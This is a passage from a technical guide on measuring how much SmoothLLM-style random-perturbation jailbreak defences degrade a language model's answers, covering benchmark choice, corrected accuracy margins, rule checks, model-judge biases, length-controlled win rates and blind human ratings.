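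A defence that works without the user's knowledge should have to meet the usefulness standard, because the operator added the errors and the user can neither see nor correct them. Competence ratings are still worth collecting because they help explain a poor result. If most of the useless answers were reasonable given the perturbed prompts, a more capable model would help little, and the operator should lower q or choose another type of perturbation.

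The competence standard is better suited to studies of users' own typos, because the typed message is all any model could have received, and the user can reread and correct it. Researchers also often have no reliable record of what the user meant to type. Liu and colleagues knew the intended text because they added the errors themselves, and they scored clean and damaged prompts the same way. Their results therefore measure usefulness, including any losses from errors that made the request impossible to recover.

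## Which tasks to use, and why multiple-choice tests are not enough

An evaluator can only detect a loss of quality on tasks where the loss would change the result. Tasks that list the possible answers are the easiest to score, and Robey and colleagues used such tasks for three of their four benchmarks of nominal performance. PIQA has two options per question, OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions with four options, and ToxiGen asks whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. From the scores, Robey and colleagues concluded that SmoothLLM "does not impose significant trade-offs between robustness and nominal performance".

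### From multiple-choice scores to written text

Robey and colleagues present these tests as a way to evaluate text generation, although none of them requires the model to write more than its choice. A conclusion about written text follows only if four premises hold, and the paper leaves most of them unstated:

1. A model must understand the questions to get its usual score.
2. SmoothLLM barely lowers the score.
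3. Combining the responses to several perturbed copies helps a written answer as much as it helps a choice between options.
4. A model that can still choose the right option from a perturbed prompt can also still write a good answer to one.

If all four are true, SmoothLLM barely lowers the quality of written answers.

A model can get part of its score without understanding anything. Guessing yields about 50% on PIQA and ToxiGen and about 25% on OpenBookQA, so only the margin above these levels is evidence of understanding. If s₀ is the score without the defence, s the score with it and c the chance level, the share of the margin that survives is

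(s − c) / (s₀ − c).

The table applies this formula to the scores for Llama 2 at q = 5% and N = 20.

| Test | Chance | No defence | Swap | Patch | Margin kept, swap | Margin kept, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 76.7% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 54% | 76% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.8% | 24.8% | 25.6% | none | 7% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 49.3% | none | none |

On OpenBookQA, swap lowered Llama 2's score by nine percentage points, which was its entire margin over chance. On ToxiGen, the model scored barely above chance even without the defence, so its score would have changed little if the defence had destroyed every prompt. Robey and colleagues nevertheless call the clean and defended scores on these two tasks "particularly close". Of the three tasks, only PIQA had a clean Llama 2 score well above chance, and swap removed almost half of that margin. The results for Vicuna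 are similar, with swap leaving 59% of the margin on PIQA and none on OpenBookQA.

"Close" is a fairer description at q = 2%, where Llama 2 scored 32.2% on OpenBookQA with swap and N = 20, keeping 82% of its margin.

The corrected figures are estimates. On 500 questions, the size of OpenBookQA's standard test set, guessing has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so 24.8% and 25.6% are both indistinguishable from chance. A model that understands nothing will also score below 25% if it sometimes replies without naming an option and the scorer marks those replies as wrong. An evaluator can measure this lower score by running the test at q = 100%, then use it in place of c.

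The premise about combining responses fails because, as explained earlier, a written answer comes from a single perturbed copy. Scores at N = 20 are therefore a poor guide to written text, and scores at N = 2 are a better one. If a single copy leads to the right option with probability p, and the wrapper breaks ties at random, two copies give

p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p,

which is the accuracy of one copy. At q = 5% and N = 2, Llama 2 scored 55.1% on PIQA with swap and 58.0% with patch, or 19% and 30% of its margin. This reading assumes that the vote was between the options. If Robey and colleagues counted ties as errors, the true accuracy of a single copy was higher.

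Writing an answer can also require more information from the question than choosing one. Suppose a question in the style of PIQA asks how to stop a cut apple from turning brown, and the options are to rub it with lemon juice or to leave it in the sun. If a perturbation makes "turning brown" unreadable, the model can still pick the lemon juice, because the options give it enough information to choose. A user asking for advice supplies no options, so with the same perturbation the model may explain how to store whole apples instead.

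Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate the damage. SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt, including any answer options. An option label such as "B" is a single character, so swap selects it with probability q, and a model that picks the right option may then give a label that the scorer doesn't recognise.

Liu and colleagues compare multiple-choice and written answers directly, though with simulated typing errors instead of uniformly random characters. At the highest error rate, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 6% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It lost 5% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and 33% on IFEval, whose prompts contain conditions that a program can check. The MMLU loss was therefore close to the loss on MT-Bench but much smaller than the loss on IFEval. MMLU and IFEval also disagreed about which model lost more. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than ChatGPT-5.2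 on MMLU (10% against 6%) but less on IFEval (23% against 33%).

A smoothing defence can also greatly lower scores on open-ended tasks. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothLLM roughly halved Vicuna's score on IFEval.

### What multiple-choice tests are still good for

A fall in multiple-choice accuracy is good evidence that a perturbation has damaged understanding, but the absence of a fall proves little. Multiple-choice tests are therefore useful for ruling out bad settings before paying for ratings of written answers. A program can score thousands of responses in seconds, without human raters or a model judge.

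Multiple-choice tests also allow quick comparisons between settings. On PIQA, for example, Robey and colleagues found that q = 2% lowered accuracy less than q = 5%. They could compare the two settings because both models scored about 77% without the defence, well above chance. Evaluators should therefore drop any multiple-choice test on which the undefended model scores near chance.

Some operators use a language model only to assign labels, for example to sort customers' messages by topic. A test with a fixed set of answers is right for them if the wrapper votes over the labels and the test uses messages like those the model will receive.

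### USEBench, a hybrid

USEBench, a benchmark by Mai and colleagues, is a partial step towards testing written answers. Its usefulness section has 570 questions, ten from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Mai and colleagues removed the topic introduction and sample questions that usually come before an MMLU question, because ordinary users don't supply them. They also told the model to analyse each option and give its answer in a set format.

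The model writes out its reasoning, but a script checks only the final answer, so a muddled explanation followed by the right option is still marked correct. The accuracy score therefore reflects the model's understanding and its use of the required format, but not the quality of its writing.

With q = 10% and N = 2, SmoothLLM changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point on any of the seven models. GPT-4 scored 77% with and without it, and Vicuna fell from 48% to 47%. These results are hard to reconcile with the PIQA scores, where q = 5% removed most of the margin at N = 2.

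The procedure may explain the difference. Mai and colleagues sent the models both the original and the perturbed prompts and evaluated the responses together, but did not specify how they combined them. If they averaged one clean and two perturbed responses, a true loss of 15 percentage points would appear as 10. If they gave priority to the response to the clean prompt, the loss could disappear. However, the perturbed copies did affect another part of USEBench, where needless refusals rose on all seven models. The accuracy figures are still weak evidence that answers to perturbed prompts are as good as answers to clean ones, and repeating the test with only perturbed prompts would easily settle the matter.

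Two of the models also scored so low that their accuracy had little room to fall. If all the questions have four options, as in MMLU, Llama 2's 31% is only six percentage points above the 25% expected by chance, and Mistral-v0.2, which made many formatting errors, scored below chance.

### Open-ended test sets

IFEval, published in 2023, has 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check. One prompt asks for a detailed review of the film *The Social Network*, in English and without capital letters. Robey and colleagues used IFEval as their fourth benchmark. It suits perturbation tests because a few damaged characters can remove a condition. But a program that looks for capital letters will also accept a lower-case review of a different film. Of the six properties described earlier, IFEval measures obedience to constraints and reveals little about fidelity, correctness or completeness.

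AlpacaEval is broader, with 805 general instructions from five earlier collections. A model judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Many of the prompts are general questions with few exact details, so a model can often answer well from a damaged copy. Hase and colleagues used the full set. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used a subset of 200 prompts, 40 from each collection. The five collections differ in size, so the subset gives more weight to the smaller ones than the full set does, and scores on the two are not directly comparable.

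MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. The follow-up might ask the model to rewrite its first answer under a new condition, so misreading the first question can spoil both answers. A test of single prompts cannot detect this effect. However, MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category.

Newer sets use requests from real users. WildBench (2024) has 1,024 difficult tasks from logs of chatbot conversations. Arena-Hard (2024) has 500 demanding prompts from a website where visitors compare models, and a 2025 version added creative writing. These prompts are closer to what a deployed model receives. Some already contain typing errors, and the perturbation adds to them, as it would in practice.

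Research on perturbed prompts still relies mostly on the older sets. Hase and colleagues used AlpacaEval and IFEval in 2025, and Liu and colleagues used IFEval, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, a forerunner of AlpacaEval, in 2026. The age of these sets matters less here than it would in a ranking of the newest models. Even when every strong model scores 95% on a set, which makes it useless for ranking them, researchers can still use it to detect that a perturbation lowers the score to 70%.

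### Criteria for choosing tasks

The undefended model must do well enough on a task for its score to have room to fall. However, keeping only the prompts that the model answered well when they were clean can produce an apparent loss that the perturbation did not cause. Suppose a model answers each prompt in a set well 70% of the time. On a second attempt, it will still answer only 70% of the selected prompts well. Since all the selected first answers were good, comparing the two rounds would show a loss of 30 percentage points even without perturbation. After selecting prompts, the evaluator should therefore collect new answers to the clean versions and use those as the baseline.

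Very easy prompts cause the opposite problem. A model may give a satisfactory answer to a request for a joke even if it can read only the word "joke". The set should include some prompts that the undefended model answers well only if it can read the whole request.

The effect of a perturbation depends on prompt length. Very short prompts such as "Tell me a joke." are unchanged at q = 5%, so a test set with many of them will make the defence look harmless. In a 3,000-character prompt, a patch at the same rate overwrites about 25 consecutive words, which may remove a complete sentence. Evaluators should use test prompts whose lengths match those the model will receive, and report results separately for short and long prompts.

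The set also needs prompts with exact details, which a model often cannot restore from context. A reminder that invoice 4471 for £318.50 is due on 14 March keeps both numbers and the date intact in only about 40% of draws with swap at q = 5%, while a request for a poem about autumn has no comparable details to lose. The evaluator can count the names, numbers, dates, negations and format conditions in each clean prompt and check whether the loss grows with the count.

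Using several kinds of task guards against conclusions that hold for only one. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of typing errors varied widely even among tests with a single right answer. Their highest error rate lowered scores by about 3 percentage points on HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores fell by 5 to 19 points, depending on the model.

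Public test sets also risk contamination, meaning that a model saw the prompts during training. The model may then recognise a damaged prompt from memory, which makes the measured loss in quality too small. IFEval, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench have all been public since 2023, so newer models may well have seen them. To check for this, evaluators can write new prompts of the same kinds and compare the losses. If the loss is clearly larger on the new prompts, memorisation probably reduced the loss on the public ones.

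### Which text to perturb

A model's input usually contains more than the user's words. The operator may add a system prompt with standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The chat software adds markers that separate the speakers, and the user may paste in a document or code. Two tests with the same q can produce very different results if they perturb different parts of this input.

Hase and colleagues' defence adds noise to the model's internal representation of the user's content only. It leaves the system prompt and the markers intact because these are fixed and an attacker cannot change them. The same reasoning applies to character changes, so a test of a smoothing defence should normally leave the system prompt unperturbed, unless the actual wrapper changes it.

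The position of the instructions can affect the result. If an evaluator moves "answer in three bullet points" from the user's message to an unperturbed system prompt, the model will always receive it intact, so the test will understate how often such an instruction is lost when users type it themselves.

Operators need to decide explicitly whether to perturb pasted documents. Exempting them protects their wording but also lets through any attack string they contain. If the wrapper perturbs them, the type of perturbation matters. Suppose q = 5% and a 3,000-character message consists of a 60-character instruction followed by a document. Swap changes three characters of the instruction on average. Patch touches the instruction in only about 2% of draws and otherwise overwrites 150 characters of the document. Losing those characters may not affect a short summary, but it may prevent the model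 from answering a question about one clause of a contract.

Code is more sensitive to perturbation than prose, because one changed character can rename a variable or break the syntax. If the user asks the model to find a bug, the perturbation may add several more, and the model may report those instead of the original. Perturbation affects a request to correct a paragraph's spelling much less, since the model can correct the added errors along with the user's. The test set should contain both kinds of task, and the evaluator should keep the clean text of every document and program for comparison.

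For conversations, the evaluator also has to specify whether the wrapper perturbs earlier messages again at each turn and whether it changes the model's previous replies.

### An example mix

The mix below is for a general chatbot with a wrapper that perturbs the whole of the user's latest message. The shares are illustrative.

| Task | Share of prompts | Example | Exact details |
|---|---|---|---|
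| General advice and creative writing | 20% | Suggest a theme for a retirement party. | Few |
| Messages with names, dates and amounts | 20% | Remind Priya that invoice 4471 for £318.50 is due on 14 March. | Many |
| Conditions that a program can check | 15% | Describe Lisbon in exactly three bullet points, without using the word "city". | Many |
| Work on a pasted document | 15% | Summarise this notice for the tenants and give the date of the inspection. | Some |
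| Writing or repairing code | 10% | Why does this function return an empty list? | Many |
| Questions with one right answer | 10% | A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? | Many |
| Follow-up requests in a conversation | 5% | Make that shorter and leave out the second example. | Some |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 5% | How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop? | Few |

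IFEval can supply the prompts with checkable conditions, and WildBench can supply some of the advice, writing and code. The evaluator should write the messages with names and amounts from scratch, because these messages need many details and no model can have seen new ones. An operator with records of real use should base the shares on those records. The evaluator should report results for each row separately, since an overall average depends on the chosen shares and could hide a severe loss in one row, such as the messages with amounts and dates.

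## Scoring answers by program and by model judge

A test of 300 prompts at four perturbation rates, with five draws each, produces 6,000 answers. Few evaluators can pay people to read them all. Programs and model judges (language models that rate answers or pick the better of two) can score every answer, but each misses some failures.

### Rule checks

IFEval is the prompt set that studies in this field most often use to score written answers by program. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defined its 25 types of rule, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. A short program checks each rule. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all rules that the answers follow, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answers follow every rule.

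Both scores have a strict and a loose version. The strict check tests the response as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests seven edited copies, one for each possible combination of removing the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line, and the last line. Under the loose check, the rule counts as followed if any of the eight versions passes.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a note inviting Tom to dinner on Friday. Use at most 40 words and no commas. Finish with the exact phrase: See you soon". The model writes three lines:

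1. `Sure, here is the note:`
2. `Hi Tom! Come to dinner on Friday at seven. I am making lasagne.`
3. `**See you soon**`

| Rule | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Pass | Pass |
| No commas | Fail (comma in the first line) | Pass without the first line |
| Exact closing phrase | Fail (asterisks) | Pass without the asterisks |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 33% | 100% |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0% | 100% |

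The loose verdict is fairer here, because Tom would receive a note that meets all the conditions. But Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also passes some answers that break a rule, such as one that meets the word limit only after the program deletes its first line. In their test, GPT-4's prompt-level score rose from 76.9% with strict checks to 79.3% with loose ones, and its instruction-level score rose from 83.6% to 85.4%. Two studies that use different versions can therefore report different scores for the same model.

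Prompt-level accuracy usually falls faster than rule-level accuracy under perturbation, because a model fails the whole prompt if it breaks one rule. If a model follows each rule independently with a probability of 90%, it follows all three rules of a prompt 73% of the time. If perturbation lowers the probability to 80%, it follows all three 51% of the time. Robey and colleagues reported accuracy at both levels, while Hase and colleagues reported only loose prompt-level accuracy.

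When prompts are perturbed, evaluators should report the strict score as well as the loose one, because a model may open its answer with a line such as "Your message seems to contain some typos, but here is the note:". The loose check deletes this line, even though the user would see it. If strict accuracy falls more than loose accuracy as q rises, the model is probably adding such remarks.

An answer can pass every rule check and still be useless, as the lower-case review of the wrong film showed. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and its only checkable rule is to use fewer than 487 words. The answer "I cannot make sense of your question." would pass. An evaluator can measure how much of a score requires no understanding by submitting the same sentence like this for every prompt. The resulting accuracy is a floor, like the chance level of a multiple-choice test.

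The checker must take its rules from the clean prompt, because if a perturbation turns "40 words" into "4k words", the user still wanted 40. One of the 25 rule types needs care because it tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. A model fails this check if it copies the perturbed request exactly, and passes if it restores the original text without comment. This is the right result for the user, even though the model that failed was following the instruction.

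Evaluators can write similar checks for their own prompts. For the reminder to Priya, a program can look for "4471", "£318.50" and "14 March" in the answer, allowing for variants such as "March 14". For code, it can run the answer against test cases. These checks detect altered details that a human reader might overlook.

### Similarity to the clean answer

Another approach compares the answer to a perturbed prompt with an answer to the clean prompt. The simplest measure, word overlap, divides the number of distinct words that both answers contain by the number of distinct words in either. Embedding similarity uses a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, u or v, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

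cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

An embedding can recognise that "Please pay by Friday" and "The payment is due on Friday" are close in meaning, although they share few words. But it may barely register a wrong digit, and word overlap has the same weakness. Suppose these are three answers to the request for a reminder:

| Answer | Source | Overlap with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Priya, invoice 4471 for £318.50 is due on 14 March. | Clean prompt | 100% |
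| Dear Priya, please pay £318.50 by 14 March (invoice 4471). | Clean prompt, second run | 40% |
| Hi Priya, invoice 4171 for £318.50 is due on 14 March. | Perturbed prompt | 83% |

The only wrong answer has twice the overlap of the correct alternative.

A similarity score needs the baseline described earlier, the similarity between different answers to the same clean prompt. With five answers to the clean prompt and five to perturbed copies, there are 10 clean–clean pairs and 25 clean–perturbed pairs. If S_cc and S_cp are the average similarities of these two groups, the change due to perturbation is

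D = S_cc − S_cp.

The evaluator computes D for each prompt and averages over prompts. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers to the clean prompt are nearly identical, so S_cc is close to 1 and D counts every harmless rewording of the answer as a change. A better baseline then is the similarity between the answer to the clean prompt and the answer to a careful paraphrase of that prompt.

BERTScore, a more elaborate measure, matches each token of an answer to the most similar token of a reference answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that even such measures work poorly on open-ended tasks, because it is hard to collect enough references to cover the range of valid answers. Sampling ten clean answers and keeping the highest similarity reduces this problem, but a good answer that differs from all ten can still score badly. Similarity is therefore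 best used for screening. A value of D near zero suggests that the answers have hardly changed, apart from small details, while a large value is a reason to check whether they have become worse.

### Perplexity and MAUVE

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For an answer of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity, so the score can show whether perturbation has made the answers less fluent. Dull or repetitive text is easy to predict, so it also gets a good (low) score.

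MAUVE, a measure from 2021, compares two collections of texts. It converts each text into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters and counts how often each collection falls into each cluster. It combines the differences between these frequencies into one number, which is close to 1 if the collections are alike and close to 0 if they have little in common. An evaluator could use it to compare all the answers to clean prompts with all the answers to perturbed ones. A low score would show a general shift, for example towards apologies or very short replies.

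Neither average perplexity nor the MAUVE score depends on which answer belongs to which prompt. Suppose a program shuffled 500 good answers among the prompts, so that a gardener who asked about slugs received a risotto recipe. Nearly every user would have a useless answer, but both scores would stay the same. A model that misinterprets perturbed prompts but answers fluently can therefore score well on both.

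Computing each token's probability given the clean prompt makes perplexity sensitive to the request. For example, a guide to keeping pet slugs is much less likely after a question about protecting lettuce than after one about slug care. However, this version also penalises good but unusual answers, and it favours answers in the scoring model's style.

### Ratings, comparisons and the reference answer

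A model judge can read both the request and the answer, so it can detect when a fluent answer is about the wrong subject. With single ratings, the judge scores each answer on its own, as when Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate MT-Bench answers. With paired comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the tested answer over a reference answer, with ties usually counted as half a win.

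Ratings can show that an answer is unusable, which a comparison can miss because one of two unusable answers may still win. Comparisons are often better at separating answers that would both get 8 out of 10, but the win rate depends heavily on the reference answer.

Ji and colleagues compared Vicuna's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Vicuna won 86.9% of the comparisons without a defence and 58.7% behind SmoothLLM with swap. Hase and colleagues used stored answers from Vicuna itself as the reference, and the corresponding win rates were 61.5% and 27.8%. The losses are 28 and 34 percentage points, but they are almost the same in log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)) for a win rate w, at 1.5 and 1.4. The studies also used different judges and prompts, so the close match may be a coincidence. A weak reference can still hide a loss by making the initial win rate very high,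 since a drop of 1.5 in log-odds lowers a win rate of 50% to 18%, but a win rate of 99% only to 96%.

Liu and colleagues found that typing errors lowered ChatGPT-5.2's IFEval score by a third, but the same errors lowered its win rate on AlpacaFarm only from 92.2% to 91.4%. A weak reference may partly explain the small drop, because answers that beat the reference easily can lose some quality and still win. AlpacaFarm's prompts also contain fewer exact conditions than IFEval's, so there were fewer for the errors to garble.

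The most informative reference is usually the same model's answer to the clean prompt. Two independent answers to the clean prompt should each win 50% of the time, so any drop below 50% for the perturbed prompt is the effect of the perturbation. Hase and colleagues measured a win rate of 61.5% without a defence, which suggests that their stored answers came from a different version of Vicuna or from different settings.

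### Agreement with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench answers that human experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts in 79% to 85% of cases, excluding those the experts called ties. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the chance level and 1 if perfect, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from the ties that the percentages exclude, although the paper attributes it to chance agreement. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties matter here because a light perturbation often produces an answer as good as the original.

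The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in about 96% of cases. GPT-4o, the judge used by Liu and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues, did so in 67%, when guessing would give about 50%. It had nearly matched the best judges on MT-Bench. A judge's agreement with general human preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can detect factual errors or mistakes in calculation.

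Evaluators can test a judge by planting errors in good answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters answers in five ways: it cuts off the ending, reorders the sentences, changes numbers, removes names or adds repeated sentences. Changed numbers and missing names resemble the damage from perturbed prompts. If a judge prefers the original to the altered answer only slightly more than half the time, much of this damage won't show up in its win rates.

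### Order and style biases

Many model judges favour the first answer in a pair, or the second, because of its position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared pairs of answers containing advertisements, and swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average. Long answers can make the problem worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 79% of the pairs in one set.

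The bias also varies between tasks. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer at a rate within about 4 percentage points of 50%. On SummEval, a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs. Evaluators therefore need to measure order bias on their own answers. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict each time. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly consistent across such repeats but had a strong order bias.

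Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts prevents the bias from favouring one side. It does not recover the lost information. If the judge decides by position alone in a share b of the pairs, and by content in the rest, the measured win rate is

(1 − b) · w + b/2,

where w is the win rate by content. With b = 30%, a true win rate of 35% appears as 39.5%, so the loss from the 50% baseline looks like 10.5 points instead of 15. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found order bias mostly on pairs of similar quality. It will therefore conceal small losses at low perturbation rates more than large losses at high ones.

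Ratings of single answers also have an order bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the ratings depend on the order in which the instructions list the possible scores. To correct for this, the study rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in each position.

Researchers also worry that judges score their own answers too highly. A high score alone does not prove bias, because the answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted quality score from the judge's score, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how the judge treats its own wrong answers and those of an equally capable model. The results are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when the judge was not told who had produced the work, but labels reading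 "self" or "other" shifted the scores even when the labels were false. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference on programming tasks after matching answers for how predictable they were to the judge.

Self-preference matters less here than in a ranking of different models. The same model answers both the clean and perturbed prompts, so a judge's bias toward its style will raise the scores of both sets of answers. The finding on labels is more relevant, so the evaluator should not tell the judge which answer came from a perturbed prompt or that the test involves perturbation.

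### Length bias and length control

Model judges have often preferred longer answers. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and its win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3%. The bias may now be weaker, as Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they tested. Such low correlations are surprising, since longer answers are often more complete. Evaluators should still check their own judge with padded answers.

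Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates the win rate if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers z_m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ),

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Here z_m is the tested model's answer to instruction x, and z_b is the reference model's answer. The formula has three terms:

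- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- The second term is the effect of length. The standard deviation s of the length differences puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function limits the influence of extreme differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this judge's verdicts.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

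After fitting the model, they remove the length term and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

With this correction, the win rate of the same GPT-4 version varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking by human visitors to the Chatbot Arena website rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

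The correction suits comparisons between models whose typical answer lengths differ. When a prompt is perturbed, an answer may also be short because the model could not interpret the request. Suppose 70% of the answers are of normal length and win half their comparisons, while the other 30% are one-line requests for clarification and win only 2%. The plain win rate is 36%. If the regression can distinguish the two groups only by length, it attributes the losses to length, with a φ of about 4, and estimates θ_m − θ_b as zero. The length-controlled win rate is then 50%, which hides the harm done by the perturbation.

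Dubois and colleagues recognised that this problem could be caused deliberately. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference and similar to it in length. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate without a safeguard was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes more of the defeats to the model. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still over three times the plain rate.

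In a perturbation test, the plain win rate should be the main result because the user receives the short answer at its actual length. The length-controlled rate is still useful as a second figure because a perturbed prompt can also make answers longer, for example when the model restates the request or covers several interpretations, and a judge may reward the extra text. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should read the unusually short and long answers. Hase and colleagues reported only the length-controlled rate, so if SmoothLLM shortened Vicuna's answers, the true loss may be larger than the reported fall from 61.5% to 27.8%.

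### Which prompt the judge should see

The judge should normally see the clean prompt, because that is what the user wanted answered. Suppose a user writes "Give me three tips for freezing bread." and a one-letter swap at q = 5% changes "bread" to "bream". The model explains how to gut the fish, wrap it tightly and use it within three months, while the reference answer, written from the clean prompt, advises slicing the loaf first.

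| Prompt shown to the judge | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give me three tips for freezing bread. | Reference answer | The tested answer is about fish |
| Give me three tips for freezing bream. | Tested answer | The reference answer is about bread |

When the judge is given the perturbed prompt, it rewards the misreading and penalises the correct reference. If this happened often, the win rate could rise with q. Single ratings have the same problem, since the fish advice might get full marks.

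An evaluator can make this mistake without noticing. Evaluation software often stores each prompt beside its answer and sends both to the judge. If the code that perturbs the prompts overwrites the stored copy, the judge receives the perturbed prompt instead of the original. Liu and colleagues applied typing errors only to the model's inputs and kept the evaluation procedure fixed, which suggests that their judge received clean prompts, but they do not say so explicitly. Any report of a perturbation test should include the full text sent to the judge for at least one example.

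No published study appears to have scored the same answers against both the clean and the perturbed prompt. This comparison would take little extra work because it needs no new answers. Verdicts based on the clean prompt would measure usefulness, and single ratings based on the perturbed prompt would measure competence, so the evaluator should report them separately. Showing the judge both prompts at once is riskier, because it may rate a useless answer too leniently when the prompt is badly damaged.

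Noise can also reach the judge through the answer, if the model copies misspelled words from the prompt. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added spelling and punctuation errors that were meant to preserve the meaning of responses, and asked four judges which of two options each response supported. It warns that such noise can distort what judges appear to find. Evaluators should leave errors in the answers, since users would see them. But if many answers contain copied errors, it is worth correcting the spelling in a sample and judging those answers again, to see how much of the drop in score is due to spelling alone.

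### Counting refusals, questions and remarks

A win rate of 40% could mean that all the answers are slightly worse than the reference. It could also mean that 80% are as good as the reference and the other 20% are requests for clarification that always lose. These cases call for different remedies, so the evaluator should sort the responses as well as score them:

- attempts to answer the request;
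- refusals on grounds of safety or policy;
- requests for clarification without an answer;
- complaints that the text is unreadable, without an answer.

The evaluator should use a separate yes-or-no label to record whether an attempted answer remarks on typos or garbled text. As a baseline, the evaluator should apply the same labels to answers to clean prompts.

Lists of key phrases are a poor way to assign these labels. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" will count a letter of condolence as a refusal and miss "That isn't something I can help with." Ji and colleagues noted that nobody can list every possible refusal, so they used a language model to identify refusals instead. The model needs a definition of each label. If it only decided whether a response is a refusal, it would group complaints about garbled text with normal answers, as SmoothLLM's keyword test does.

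### Choosing a score for each quality

Similarity and MAUVE are missing from the table below because they measure change, which may be harmless.

| Quality | Suitable automatic score | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity, or a judge's rating of the answer alone | Repetitive text, which has a low perplexity |
| Fidelity | A judge that sees the clean prompt, plus a program that looks for names, dates and amounts | Small changes of meaning outside the listed details |
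| Correctness | Known answers, test cases for code, or a judge that does well on objectively scored pairs | Errors the judge would make itself |
| Obedience to constraints | Rule checks at both levels, strict and loose | Conditions such as "use a funny tone", which no simple program can check |
| Completeness | A judge that sees the clean prompt, with the plain win rate as the main result | Padding that looks like detail |
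| No needless refusal | Counts of response types for clean and perturbed prompts | Answers that avoid the request without openly refusing |

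## Human ratings, sample sizes and repeated draws

Only people can confirm that a model judge's verdicts match what users want. People read slowly, so the evaluator also has to work out how many prompts and perturbed copies are needed to detect a given drop in quality.

### A blind comparison

Each rater reads the clean prompt and two answers, one that the model wrote from the clean prompt and one that it wrote from a perturbed copy. The software shows the answers in random order and hides where they came from. The rater then answers two questions:

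- Fidelity, for each answer: does it deal with what the user asked for? (yes, partly or no)
- Usefulness, for the pair: which answer would help this user more? (first, second or about the same)

Suppose a user wants a note telling the landlord that the heating has failed, and the perturbation changes "heating" to "seating". The model answers the perturbed prompt with a polite note about a broken chair, and the clean prompt with two blunt lines about the heating. The rater should prefer the blunt note, and the fidelity score would show that the polite one lost because it was about the wrong problem. If both notes were about the heating, a preference would reflect some other difference, such as a missing detail.

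Raters need the option of a tie. Without it, they have to guess between equally good answers, which adds noise.

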